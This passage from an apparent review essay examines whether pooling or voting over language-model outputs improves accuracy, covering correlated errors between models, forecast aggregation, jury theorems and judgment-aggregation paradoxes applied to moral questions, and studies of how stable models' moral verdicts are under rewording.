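In all four studies, the agreed answers were more accurate on average than the mean of the same three models' first answers. For the jars, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164, which roughly means being off by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.8. Showing the models one another's estimates without letting them chat also helped, but less. The pooled group answers were better on 19 of the 25 sabotage cases and 31 of the 44 football questions.

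The gain disappeared when the three participants were copies of one model. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested this with each of the three models, on the jars and on 20 of the papers. Discussion did not clearly improve on the mean of the copies' first answers in any of the six comparisons. They conclude that the benefit depends on having different models.

But the mixed groups didn't beat their best member. Gemini's first answers, averaged, were more accurate than the groups' agreed answers on the jars and the football, and Claude's were more accurate on the papers. Perhaps discussion mainly lets a group move towards its strongest member, while a mean gives the weakest member a third of the weight. A group of copies has no stronger member to follow, but a mixed group would still benefit from discussion, because nobody knew beforehand which model to trust. Gemini, for example, was the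 best on the jars and the worst at detecting sabotage.

Ferreira and colleagues found no such benefit when different models discussed questions with definite answers. Eighty teams of three models averaged 88.4% after a debate, compared with 89.4% for a vote over nine independent samples from the same models. The kind of answer may explain the difference. Voting usually discards a single absurd answer, which could distort a mean of numerical estimates, so discussion has fewer errors to correct.

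### Pooling models without discussion

In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) compared variety within a model with variety between models. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision estimated the weights of people, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products from photographs, with 100 photographs for each task. For the two weight tasks, each model answered 75 times per photograph, 15 times at each of five temperatures.

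The most dependable method was to take one answer from each model at temperature zero and return the median of the three. This median was closer to the truth than about 68% of individual answers. Pooling the models' answers from all five temperatures did not improve significantly on it. For one photograph, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini guessed a person's weight too low and Llama guessed too high, so their biases partly cancelled. Single models sometimes did better than the median, but none was the best on every task. The prompts asked for only a number, so the samples could not vary in their written reasoning, and the test may understate what one model's samples can add.

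Biases cancel only if the models make different mistakes, and often they don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company made slightly more similar errors. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even if they came from different companies. This may be partly because accurate models fail mostly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

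*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a similar pattern for nine models from seven companies, which judged how two sentences were related or which explanation fitted a story. On three sets of questions, the panel's vote scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single model on each set scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. The two models with the most strongly correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies. Panels of human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of models. But that comparison favours the humans, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators.

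Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, where agreement is automatic. A vote over all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which beat 11 of the models and the average of about 75% expected from choosing a model at random. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, but using it instead of the vote requires knowing which model is best.

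At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the questions had four options, so at least one of 15 random guesses would be right $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the time. The 98.4% therefore isn't evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the group has collective knowledge the vote fails to recover.

### Forecasts from many models

High correlations between models' forecasting errors don't by themselves show that the models share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Since the outcome is the same for every model, even unrelated forecasts have correlated errors. If two forecasters picked probabilities independently at random with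 a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.8, which is within the range the paper reports.

Douven's test of 15 models is more direct evidence that pooling can fail. He asked them for probabilities on 94 questions from a prediction market, all settled after the models' training data ended. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The mean of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score.

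Douven then used 160 earlier questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model. The weighted forecast scored 0.241. Nine models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the forecast. Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, because models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, regardless of their own accuracy.

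Caution probably explains much of the gain too. A formula based on the difference between two models' probabilities scored 0.243, and its forecasts always stay between 27% and 73%. The weighted forecast did contain some information, since it gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain mean. But learning the weights requires an answer key for similar questions.

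The choice of questions also matters. On Douven's original 208 questions, many of which were settled before some models' training ended, the mean of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the mean of the ten larger commercial models. On the 94 new questions, the gap was only 8.9%. Much of the larger models' apparent skill was probably memory of the outcomes.

The World Cup results look far better. The mixed groups' forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, even though the models had no recent news. But there were only 44 questions, and the market's favourite won 35 of them, so knowing which teams are usually strong helped a lot. On Douven's 208 questions, the mean of the models scored 0.266, about twice the market price's 0.132. That price was from August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended. The traders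 had knowledge that pooling 15 models didn't supply.

### Which remedies add knowledge?

Temperature and personas change how a model expresses what it has learned. A prompt with a new strategy may change the model's answer by bringing out knowledge it rarely uses, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The same limit applies to copies of the model in a discussion, since all their arguments come from the same weights. A different model brings new knowledge to the extent that its training differed.

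Another option is to add information to the prompt. When Talebirad and colleagues added each product's title to its photograph, the average error of the median price estimate fell from 88% of the true price to 45%. Adding a person's height or an object's dimensions did not clearly improve the weight estimates. The researchers suggest that the title identified the product, which had been the main source of uncertainty, while height and dimensions left the person's build and the object's material uncertain.

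## What could agreement show about a moral question?

Most of the experiments so far graded the vote against an answer key. No answer key exists for the earlier question of whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare her distress. A vote over 100 samples will still produce a winning answer, but it is unclear what the result would show.

### The fact that a jury theorem assumes

Jury theorems concern the probability that a majority is right, so they all assume that one of the answers is right before anyone votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, an answer can be right because of a logical fact, as when logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, or an empirical one, as when climate experts predict a temperature. When a parliament votes on health spending, the right answer also depends on normative facts, about what is valuable or what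 people ought to do. Critics of jury theorems often doubt that such facts exist.

A jury theorem doesn't require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or does. Doctors and patients might, over decades, work out a shared standard for when a doctor may deceive a patient. A constructivist, who holds that people create moral standards rather than discover them, could call a verdict correct if it fits that standard. The encyclopedia entry accepts this as a correctness fact, provided that the standard existed before the vote. The right answer must not depend on who votes, what they discuss or how the votes are counted.

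This condition rules out defining the right answer as the one most samples give, because then the vote could never be wrong and calling it accurate would mean nothing. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, accept that in politics the right decision is sometimes just the one that a legitimate procedure produces. But they add that voters on the losing side often accept a decision as legitimate and still consider it a mistake, which makes sense only if there is a standard for the right decision apart from the vote. A model's samples also don't represent anyone, so their majority doesn't have the authority of an election.

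The wording of a question can affect whether it has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter on jury theorems, use Britain's 2016 referendum as an example. Whether voters prefer to remain in the European Union is a question about their preferences, while whether membership is better for the country calls for a judgment that can be mistaken. The ballot asked whether the country "should" remain, which has a factual answer only on some readings of "should". A prompt such as "Should the doctor lie?" is at least as ambiguous, since it could be about the law, the rules of the profession, the patient's interests or morality. If a model's sampled answers split 60 to 40, the model may have interpreted the question differently in different samples.

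### Three things a vote might estimate

Suppose that 90 of 100 samples end in "yes, the doctor may lie". This result directly estimates only how often the model gives that answer to this prompt. We would need a further premise to conclude that lying is permissible in this case, or that most people think it is.

| What the vote is supposed to show | What could check it | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
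| How this model tends to answer | More samples | None, if the prompt and settings stay the same |
| What people believe is right | A survey of those people | The model's usual answer matches theirs |
| What is right | No agreed method | A right answer exists, and the model is more likely to give it than any other |

A claim about what people believe has to specify which people, such as doctors, Norwegians or everyone who writes on the internet. Even if the model's most common answer matches that group's, the percentages may differ. If 60% of a population would answer yes and a model has learned to give that population's most common answer, 99 of 100 samples might be yes. The vote would then match the majority view but greatly exaggerate its support.

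Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish a voter who votes for what he prefers from one who votes for what he believes the majority prefers. Similarly, a prompt can ask for a moral verdict ("May the doctor lie?") or for an estimate of public opinion ("What share of Norwegian adults think the doctor may lie?"). Anyone who wants to know about public opinion should ask the second question, because its answers could be graded against a survey.

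Treating agreement as evidence of the right answer to a moral question assumes that the question has one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) contrasts questions that have a true answer, such as whether two drugs interact, with questions of policy fairness, which it describes as "typically normative rather than objectively settled". But an unsettled question can still have a right answer, as questions about drug interactions do before anyone runs a trial. People disagree about the answers to questions of fairness and also about what would settle them.

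An argument from the model's answer to public opinion, and from public opinion to the truth, can fail at either step. If the model's winning answer matches the public's on 80% of yes-or-no moral questions, the public is right on 70%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model is right on 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

### What different views of ethics can make of a stable verdict

A realist can regard some of the ten dissenting samples as lapses. In one, the model may have overlooked a detail in the prompt or lost track of a "not" while reasoning. Voting removes such lapses, as it does in arithmetic, which helps if the model tends towards the right verdict, but the realist has to explain why it would. In arithmetic, the evidence that it does comes from thousands of graded problems. The closest equivalent in ethics is the set of judgments that nearly everyone accepts. The Stanford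 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives as examples that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to care for their children. A model could get all of these right and still be unreliable on disputed questions, where the text it learned from supports both sides.

One possible explanation is that the training text includes centuries of moral argument. If people's moral beliefs tend towards the truth, a model that learns from them may do so too. But we would then have to explain why people's beliefs tend towards the truth. The philosopher William Tolhurst thought that realists could best answer one sceptical argument by supposing that people have a special ability to recognise moral truths, but that this assumption would itself need a lot of defence. Someone who claimed the same ability for a language model would have to defend that claim separately.

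Even if realism is true, a particular moral question may have no right answer. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, defines realism as the claim that there are some objective moral truths, which doesn't imply that every moral question has a right answer. Some realists grant that a question can lack a determinate answer because its terms are vague or the values involved can't be compared. A prompt that accepts only "yes" or "no" forces one of those answers in every sample, even for such a question. Allowing "there is no definite answer" as a third option would show how often the model gives that answer, though it wouldn't prove that the question has no answer.

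A constructivist can treat the vote as evidence of a shared standard. A society's codes of conduct, court rulings and ordinary arguments reflect its standard, so a model trained on them may have learned it. The vote would be most useful where no written rule covers the case. But a model trained on text from many societies might blend their standards into one that none of them holds. The standard also has to exist before the vote. This requirement could become harder to meet if people start settling moral questions by asking models, because the models' answers would then help create the standard they are supposed to reflect.

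Relativism raises a different problem, because samples that give opposite answers may not disagree at all. On one simple version, Jane's claim that eating meat is wrong means that she disapproves of it, and Eric's denial means that he doesn't, so both can be true. On a related view, a moral claim is about what the speaker's own standards permit. If one sample applies a strict duty of honesty and another weighs consequences, a relativist of this kind could accept both answers, so it would make little sense to count them as opposing votes. The prompt could avoid this by naming the standard, and the vote would then be about what that standard implies.

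Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs that could be true or false. They can still see some value in a stable verdict. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft advice for families with identical cases, and one sample in ten contradicts the rest. With single samples, one family in ten would receive the opposite advice from the others. With a majority vote over 25 samples, fewer than one in a million would. Treating like cases alike is a benefit even if there is no moral truth, and a predictable policy is easier to plan around or object to. But a stable policy can still be cruel, and a written rule would be just as stable and easier to challenge.

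### Is convergence evidence of moral truth?

Some realists argue that growing agreement on moral questions supports their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Nicholas Sturgeon, Michael Smith and Michael Huemer, and gives Smith's example of slavery, which was once intensely debated and is now much less controversial. A similar argument about science treats agreement among researchers as a reason to think they have discovered something. Agreement among 100 samples might look like the same evidence on a small scale.

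Most philosophical claims about convergence are about whether truth leads to agreement, rather than whether agreement is evidence of truth. David Wiggins proposed that people will come to agree on a true claim under favourable circumstances. Hassan, in *The Journal of Ethics*, discusses a related claim he calls the Convergence Thesis, which is that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the non-moral facts. He lists 13 philosophers as its defenders. But even if both claims are true, people might still agree on something false.

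Agreement supports a verdict only if it is more likely when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a verdict is as likely to be right as wrong. Three communities that have never been in contact all reach it, and each had a 70% chance of doing so if it is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Their agreement raises the probability that the verdict is right to 84%. Suppose instead that the agreement comes from 100 samples of a single model that learned from text favouring the verdict. The samples had a 90% chance of agreeing on the verdict if it is right and 80% if it is wrong, so their agreement raises the probability only to 53%. Another 100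 samples would add almost nothing, because the first 100 have already shown how the model tends to answer.

These figures are invented, but the reason for the difference is familiar from debates about human morality. J. L. Mackie argued that moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. According to the encyclopedia entry, if a theory of this kind also explains moral agreement better than realism does, the argument from convergence fails.

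For example, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute some of the violence in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers there were descended from herders, whose reputation for retaliation discouraged people from stealing their cattle. If this history is right, it explains why many Southerners share the attitude, so their agreement is little evidence that the attitude is correct. Samples from one model have even more in common, since they all come from the same weights.

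Shared training doesn't show that the verdict is false, though. Training also explains why a model's samples agree that 7 × 8 is 56, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt the answer. But people wrote 56 in the training text because they had counted and calculated, and because others corrected their mistakes. Realists and their critics disagree about whether anything similar explains what people have written about lying. The weight of the samples' agreement therefore depends on the human agreement behind it, and treating the two as separate evidence would be double counting.

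A realist might reply that a model is in a better position to judge than the people it learned from. Realists often attribute moral disagreement to self-interest, prejudice or ignorance of the facts. A model doesn't eat meat or own cattle, so some of these influences can't affect it directly. But they did affect the people who wrote the training text, and further training may have added the preferences of the model's developers. Showing that models have this advantage would require comparing their verdicts with those of people who have something at stake, since agreement among a model's own samples has no bearing on it.

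Some philosophers also hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is "safe", meaning that the same method could not easily have led to a false belief. Moral disagreement threatens safety if people who use the same methods reach opposite conclusions. Repeated sampling tests safety only narrowly, by checking whether one model could easily have answered the same prompt differently. It can't test whether slightly different training text or different developer instructions would have changed the verdict.

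Testing that would require separately trained models. Their agreement would count as independent evidence only if their errors overlapped much less than the panel's did in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

Agreement among a model's samples also doesn't settle disagreement among people. Sarah McGrath argues that your belief doesn't amount to knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. She applies this to hotly contested issues such as capital punishment. If all 100 of a model's answers condemn capital punishment, informed people still defend it, and the 100 answers together count as at most one more opinion against it.

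### How coherent samples produce an incoherent verdict

Moral verdicts usually rest on reasons, and a user may want to apply voting to those reasons as well. The table below shows the verdicts from three samples on three claims about the dying patient.

| | Lying here prevents serious harm | If so, lying is permissible | Lying is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample B | yes | no | no |
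| Sample C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each sample is coherent. Sample A accepts both premises and draws the conclusion. Sample B accepts that the lie would prevent serious harm but denies that this would justify it. Sample C accepts the principle but doubts that the lie would prevent serious harm. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

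The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Most of the judges can accept each condition even though most of them find him not liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that the problem can affect any group that votes on connected questions. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), experts judge whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level and whether the Arctic Ocean will then be free of ice, and their votes follow the same pattern as those in the table.

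Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always give a complete and coherent set of verdicts if it accepts every combination of coherent voters, gives all voters equal weight and treats all claims alike. Mongin (2018) recounts in *Judgment Aggregation* that this was the first of many such theorems.

The table shows why, since exactly two of the three samples accept each of its statements: the lie prevents serious harm; if the lie prevents serious harm, it is permissible; and the lie is not permissible. A rule that treats samples and claims alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory because the first two imply that the lie is permissible. Rejecting them means holding that all three are false. That is also contradictory, because in standard logic the second is false only when the lie prevents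 serious harm and is not permissible, which makes the first and third true.

Drawing more samples doesn't help either. Suppose a model gives A's pattern of answers 40% of the time, B's 35% and C's 25%. Then 75% of its samples accept that the lie prevents serious harm, 65% accept the principle, and only 40% accept that lying is permissible. As the number of samples grows, majority voting becomes more likely to accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

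Incoherent majority verdicts can be a useful warning. In Dietrich and List's model, incoherence disappears as a group grows if its members are more likely to be right than wrong on every issue, because the majority converges to the truth and the truth is coherent. So if a vote over very many samples remains incoherent, and each claim is either true or false, the model must tend to get at least one claim wrong. A user can discover this without an answer key, but can't tell which claim the model gets wrong. A coherent result is much less informative, since mistaken verdicts can also be consistent with each other.

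### Conclusions, premises or one whole sample

The simplest way to avoid the contradiction is to count votes only on the final claim, which gives "no" by two votes to one in the table. Self-consistency does this, since it discards the reasoning before counting. This is the right way to find the model's usual verdict, but the winning verdict may have no agreed reason behind it. B and C both give "no", but each rejects the other's reason. Merging the sampled answers would make this worse, because the consensus graph described earlier, which keeps every point that appears in at least half of the samples, could include both premises and the denial of the conclusion.

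Voters can also vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which gives "yes" in the table. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared this with voting on the conclusion. In their example, a university should grant tenure to a lecturer only if she is good enough at both teaching and research. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of judging each skill correctly, and half of all candidates meet each standard. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas then give the following percentages.

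| | 3 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, voting on premises | 71 | 98 |
| Right decision, voting on the conclusion | 73 | 75 |
| Right decision for the right reasons, voting on premises | 42 | 96 |
| Right decision for the right reasons, voting on the conclusion | 30 | under 1 |

With three voters, voting on the conclusion does slightly better because two mistakes can lead to the right decision. A voter who mistakes a good teacher for a bad one and overlooks her weak research still correctly votes against her. Voting on the premises does much better with 101 voters. Each voter recognises a candidate who is good at both teaching and research only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so a large vote on the conclusion rejects almost everyone who deserves tenure.

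Voting on premises may be unreliable for moral questions, even though drawing many samples takes little compute. The results for this method assume that voters are usually right about each premise, and a model may usually accept a bad moral principle.

Voting on premises does have a practical advantage for moral questions, because it separates factual claims from moral ones. Whether the lie would prevent serious harm is partly a medical question, and evidence about similar patients could help answer it. If good evidence showed that the truth would seriously harm the patient, C's verdict should change to yes, which would change the majority's verdict to yes, while B's would stay the same. A count of the final verdicts doesn't show this difference between B and C. Many other moral disputes also depend partly on facts. People may disagree about the death penalty, for example, because they have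 different beliefs about its effects.

A vote on premises can also produce a verdict that no sample gave. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects one of these conditions and accepts the other two, and no two employees reject the same one. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has a majority, so a vote on premises approves the sacrifice. This makes voting on premises unsuitable for finding out which verdict a model tends to give.

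The result also depends on which claims count as premises. Someone might be more certain that it is wrong to lie to a dying patient than of any general principle about harm, and so treat the verdict as a premise. If the vote covers only the harm and the verdict, the majority accepts the harm and rejects lying, which implies that the principle is false, as B answered. If the vote covers only the principle and the verdict, the result implies that the lie would prevent no serious harm, as C answered, though this would be a strange way to settle a medical question. Any of the three samples can therefore win. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which claims to treat as premises, and that nothing about the claims settles the disagreement. Moral philosophers often reason in both directions, revising principles to fit cases and verdicts on cases to fit principles.

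Returning one whole sample keeps its verdict and reasons together, so the result is as coherent as that sample. Letting one sample decide isn't unfair to the others, as it could be on a human committee, because samples have no right to an equal say. But returning a sample chosen at random is the same as asking the model once, so it loses whatever voting might have added.

A theorem by Dietrich and List shows how hard it is to do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the theorem applies to sets of claims like the one about lying and does not require the rule to give voters equal weight. If a rule accepts every combination of coherent voters, always gives complete and coherent verdicts, respects unanimity and decides each claim only by the votes on that claim, it must follow the same single voter every time, which for a model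 could mean always returning the first sample.

Better rules are possible if each claim doesn't have to be decided separately. One is to return the most common complete set of answers. For the model that gives A's answers 40% of the time, B's 35% and C's 25%, this returns A's set, which includes "yes", even though 60% of the samples say no. With ten claims instead of three, few samples might match on every claim, so it may be more practical to return the set that differs least from all the samples. Neither rule can choose among the three samples in the table, because each differs from the other two on exactly two claims.

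List and Pettit also describe a rule that can leave claims undecided. With three claims, it accepts a claim or its denial only if more than two thirds of the voters do. When the voters are samples, fewer than a third reject each accepted statement, so at least one sample accepts them all, even if there are three. Since that sample is coherent, the accepted statements are too. For the model with the 40-35-25 split, the rule accepts only that the lie would prevent serious harm, which has 75% support. The principle has 65% and the denial that lying is permissible has 60%, so both remain open. The user learns that the samples mostly agree about the harm but are divided on whether it would justify the lie.

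## What happens when models vote on moral and contested questions?

Researchers can't mark a language model's moral verdicts right or wrong, but they can measure three things: how stable the verdicts are when the prompt is repeated, how often they match those of some group of people, and whether they stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options. Majority voting raises stability by design, so more stable verdicts aren't evidence that voting improves the verdicts. The other two measurements are more informative, though neither can show that a verdict is morally right.

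### One sample against a vote

Few studies directly compare a single sample with a vote on moral questions. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues at Google, 2023) does so on Moral Scenarios, a multiple-choice test. Each question describes two actions and asks which of them are clearly wrong. In one example, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack and then in the suburbs, and the expected answer is that only the second is wrong. The test has an answer key because it asks what people believe, in this case about "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020".

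The model was Flan-PaLM 540B at a temperature of 0.7, and each vote used five samples. Some prompts included five solved examples. In the "thought experiment" prompts, the model first considered what-if questions, such as whether the children in a story about haircuts were happy with the result, and then made its judgment. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the key.

| Prompt | One sample | Vote of five |
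|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| Thought experiment | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| Five examples without reasoning | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Five examples with step-by-step reasoning | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Five examples with thought experiments | 72.7 | 80.5 |

Voting lowered the score by three to four points with half of the prompts. It clearly helped only when the prompt contained examples of written reasoning. Perhaps those examples made the expected answer the model's most common one on more questions, so voting could remove occasional slips. But this was one old model on one test, and Ma and colleagues note that some scenarios leave out details a fair judge would need.

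*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing ten ways of prompting four models on moral questions. It took one answer per question at temperature zero and didn't include voting. With its best prompt, each model matched the expected label on 92% to 96% of short dilemmas from the ETHICS dataset, but on only 59% to 66% of real-life conflicts from Reddit. The Reddit test had five possible labels instead of two, which explains part of the drop. The Reddit test also leaves far more room for voting to help or hurt, but the study can't show which it would do.

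### Stable verdicts that change with the wording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied how stable models' moral judgments are on similar conflicts. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to either blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

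For 200 of the posts, they drew 15 samples from each model at a temperature of 0.4 and calculated the normalized entropy of the verdicts,

$$-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A single dissenting sample among 15 gives a value of about 0.15, so GPT-4.1 must have been unanimous on at least 70% of the posts. A vote over its samples would nearly always have returned the same verdict as the first sample.

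Another model then wrote about 30,000 altered versions of the posts. Some had minor edits, such as an added remark about the weather. Others had an added persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The rest retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases. Two reviewers checked 100 altered versions and found that all kept the original conflict.

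In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts the same and changed the instructions. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (the part of the input that developers use for general instructions), or sent the post with no instructions. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. For comparison, the first row shows how often three runs on the same prompt did not match.

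| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Minor edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Persuasive line | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 30 | 27 |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39 | 11 | 21 | 19 |
| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 69 | 51 |

GPT-4.1 was the most stable model when the input stayed the same, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions appeared in a different place.

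In one post, the narrator tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

The last three rows of the table probably exaggerate the effect of instructions compared with the rows above. The posts in that test were chosen to give equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the least likely to change. Also, with no instructions, the models replied with free-form advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed only 66% of the time.

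A changed verdict is not always a mistake, because a line about what other people think adds some evidence, and a retelling can subtly alter who seems responsible. But a verdict that depends on where the instructions appear is hard to defend.

Drawing more samples with one wording gives a better estimate of how often the model reaches each verdict with that wording, but it can't show whether a different wording would change the verdicts, just as asking more people a leading question doesn't show that the question is leading.

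Voting can increase the effect of wording. Suppose a model blames the narrator 60% of the time when a story is in the first person and 40% of the time when it is in the third. With one sample for each version, the two verdicts will differ 52% of the time. With a majority vote over 101 samples for each version, they will differ about 96% of the time. When both wordings favour the same verdict, voting instead hides the difference between them.

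Verdicts changed more often with a new wording on posts where a model's samples disagreed, so repeated sampling gives some warning. In a statistical model fitted to the results, the chance of a change was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05, where samples are nearly unanimous, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. Trusting every nearly unanimous verdict would therefore have meant relying on many that rewording would reverse. Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

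Sampling across several wordings would expose the disagreement, but pooling the results can hide it again. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok seemed to rank moral principles coherently when their choices were pooled across different versions of the questions. Fewer than half of their separate sets of choices passed the same test for coherence, and the pooled rankings matched none of them.

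### More consistent without better judgment

Training can also make a model's verdicts more consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that this would also improve its judgments.

They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners. The table gives percentages for the original model, the trained model, and the original model with four well-chosen examples in its prompt.

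| Test | Original | Trained | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Chose the intended moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not tested |

The training halved the effect of option order on ambiguous dilemmas, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before and did slightly worse on the fables. The four examples made its verdicts even more consistent but also made it far more willing to accept the user's framing. Someone who checked only whether verdicts survived a change of order would have thought both methods worked very well.

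The fable test is a weak measure of moral judgment. Its answer key is each fable's traditional moral, so it may measure understanding of stories as much as ethics. The study also covers only one small model, with a single training run for each version. Even so, a model that sides with the narrator no matter who is narrating can't be judging both stories correctly, and no answer key is needed to show this. The study didn't use voting, but voting has the same limitation, because it makes a model's usual verdict more consistent without making it fairer.

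The results in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of models as judges of text, are more favourable to voting. Three models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with the articles they summarised, and each model was run three times. The table shows how well the results matched human labels, measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

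| Model | Average single run | Vote of three | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The vote beat the average run for all three models and even the best run for the last two. Turning off random sampling made each model perfectly repeatable but slightly less accurate, so here too, more consistent answers were not more accurate.

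These results are compatible with DeepMind's. Whether a summary contradicts its article is close to a factual question, and a vote helps when a model usually gets such questions right. Haldar and Hockenmaier also collected ratings of more subjective qualities, such as fluency, but the comparison with a vote covers only the yes-or-no labels.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about American elections, suggests that voting helps less as a question becomes more subjective. Votes over 20 model outputs matched the majority of three crowdworkers well for clearly defined categories, but satire remained difficult.

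### Do the samples reflect how people disagree?

A model that usually matches the human majority may still reach its verdicts differently. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of moral questions, and the human annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate. But the models and the annotators differed in the moral grounds they chose for their verdicts.

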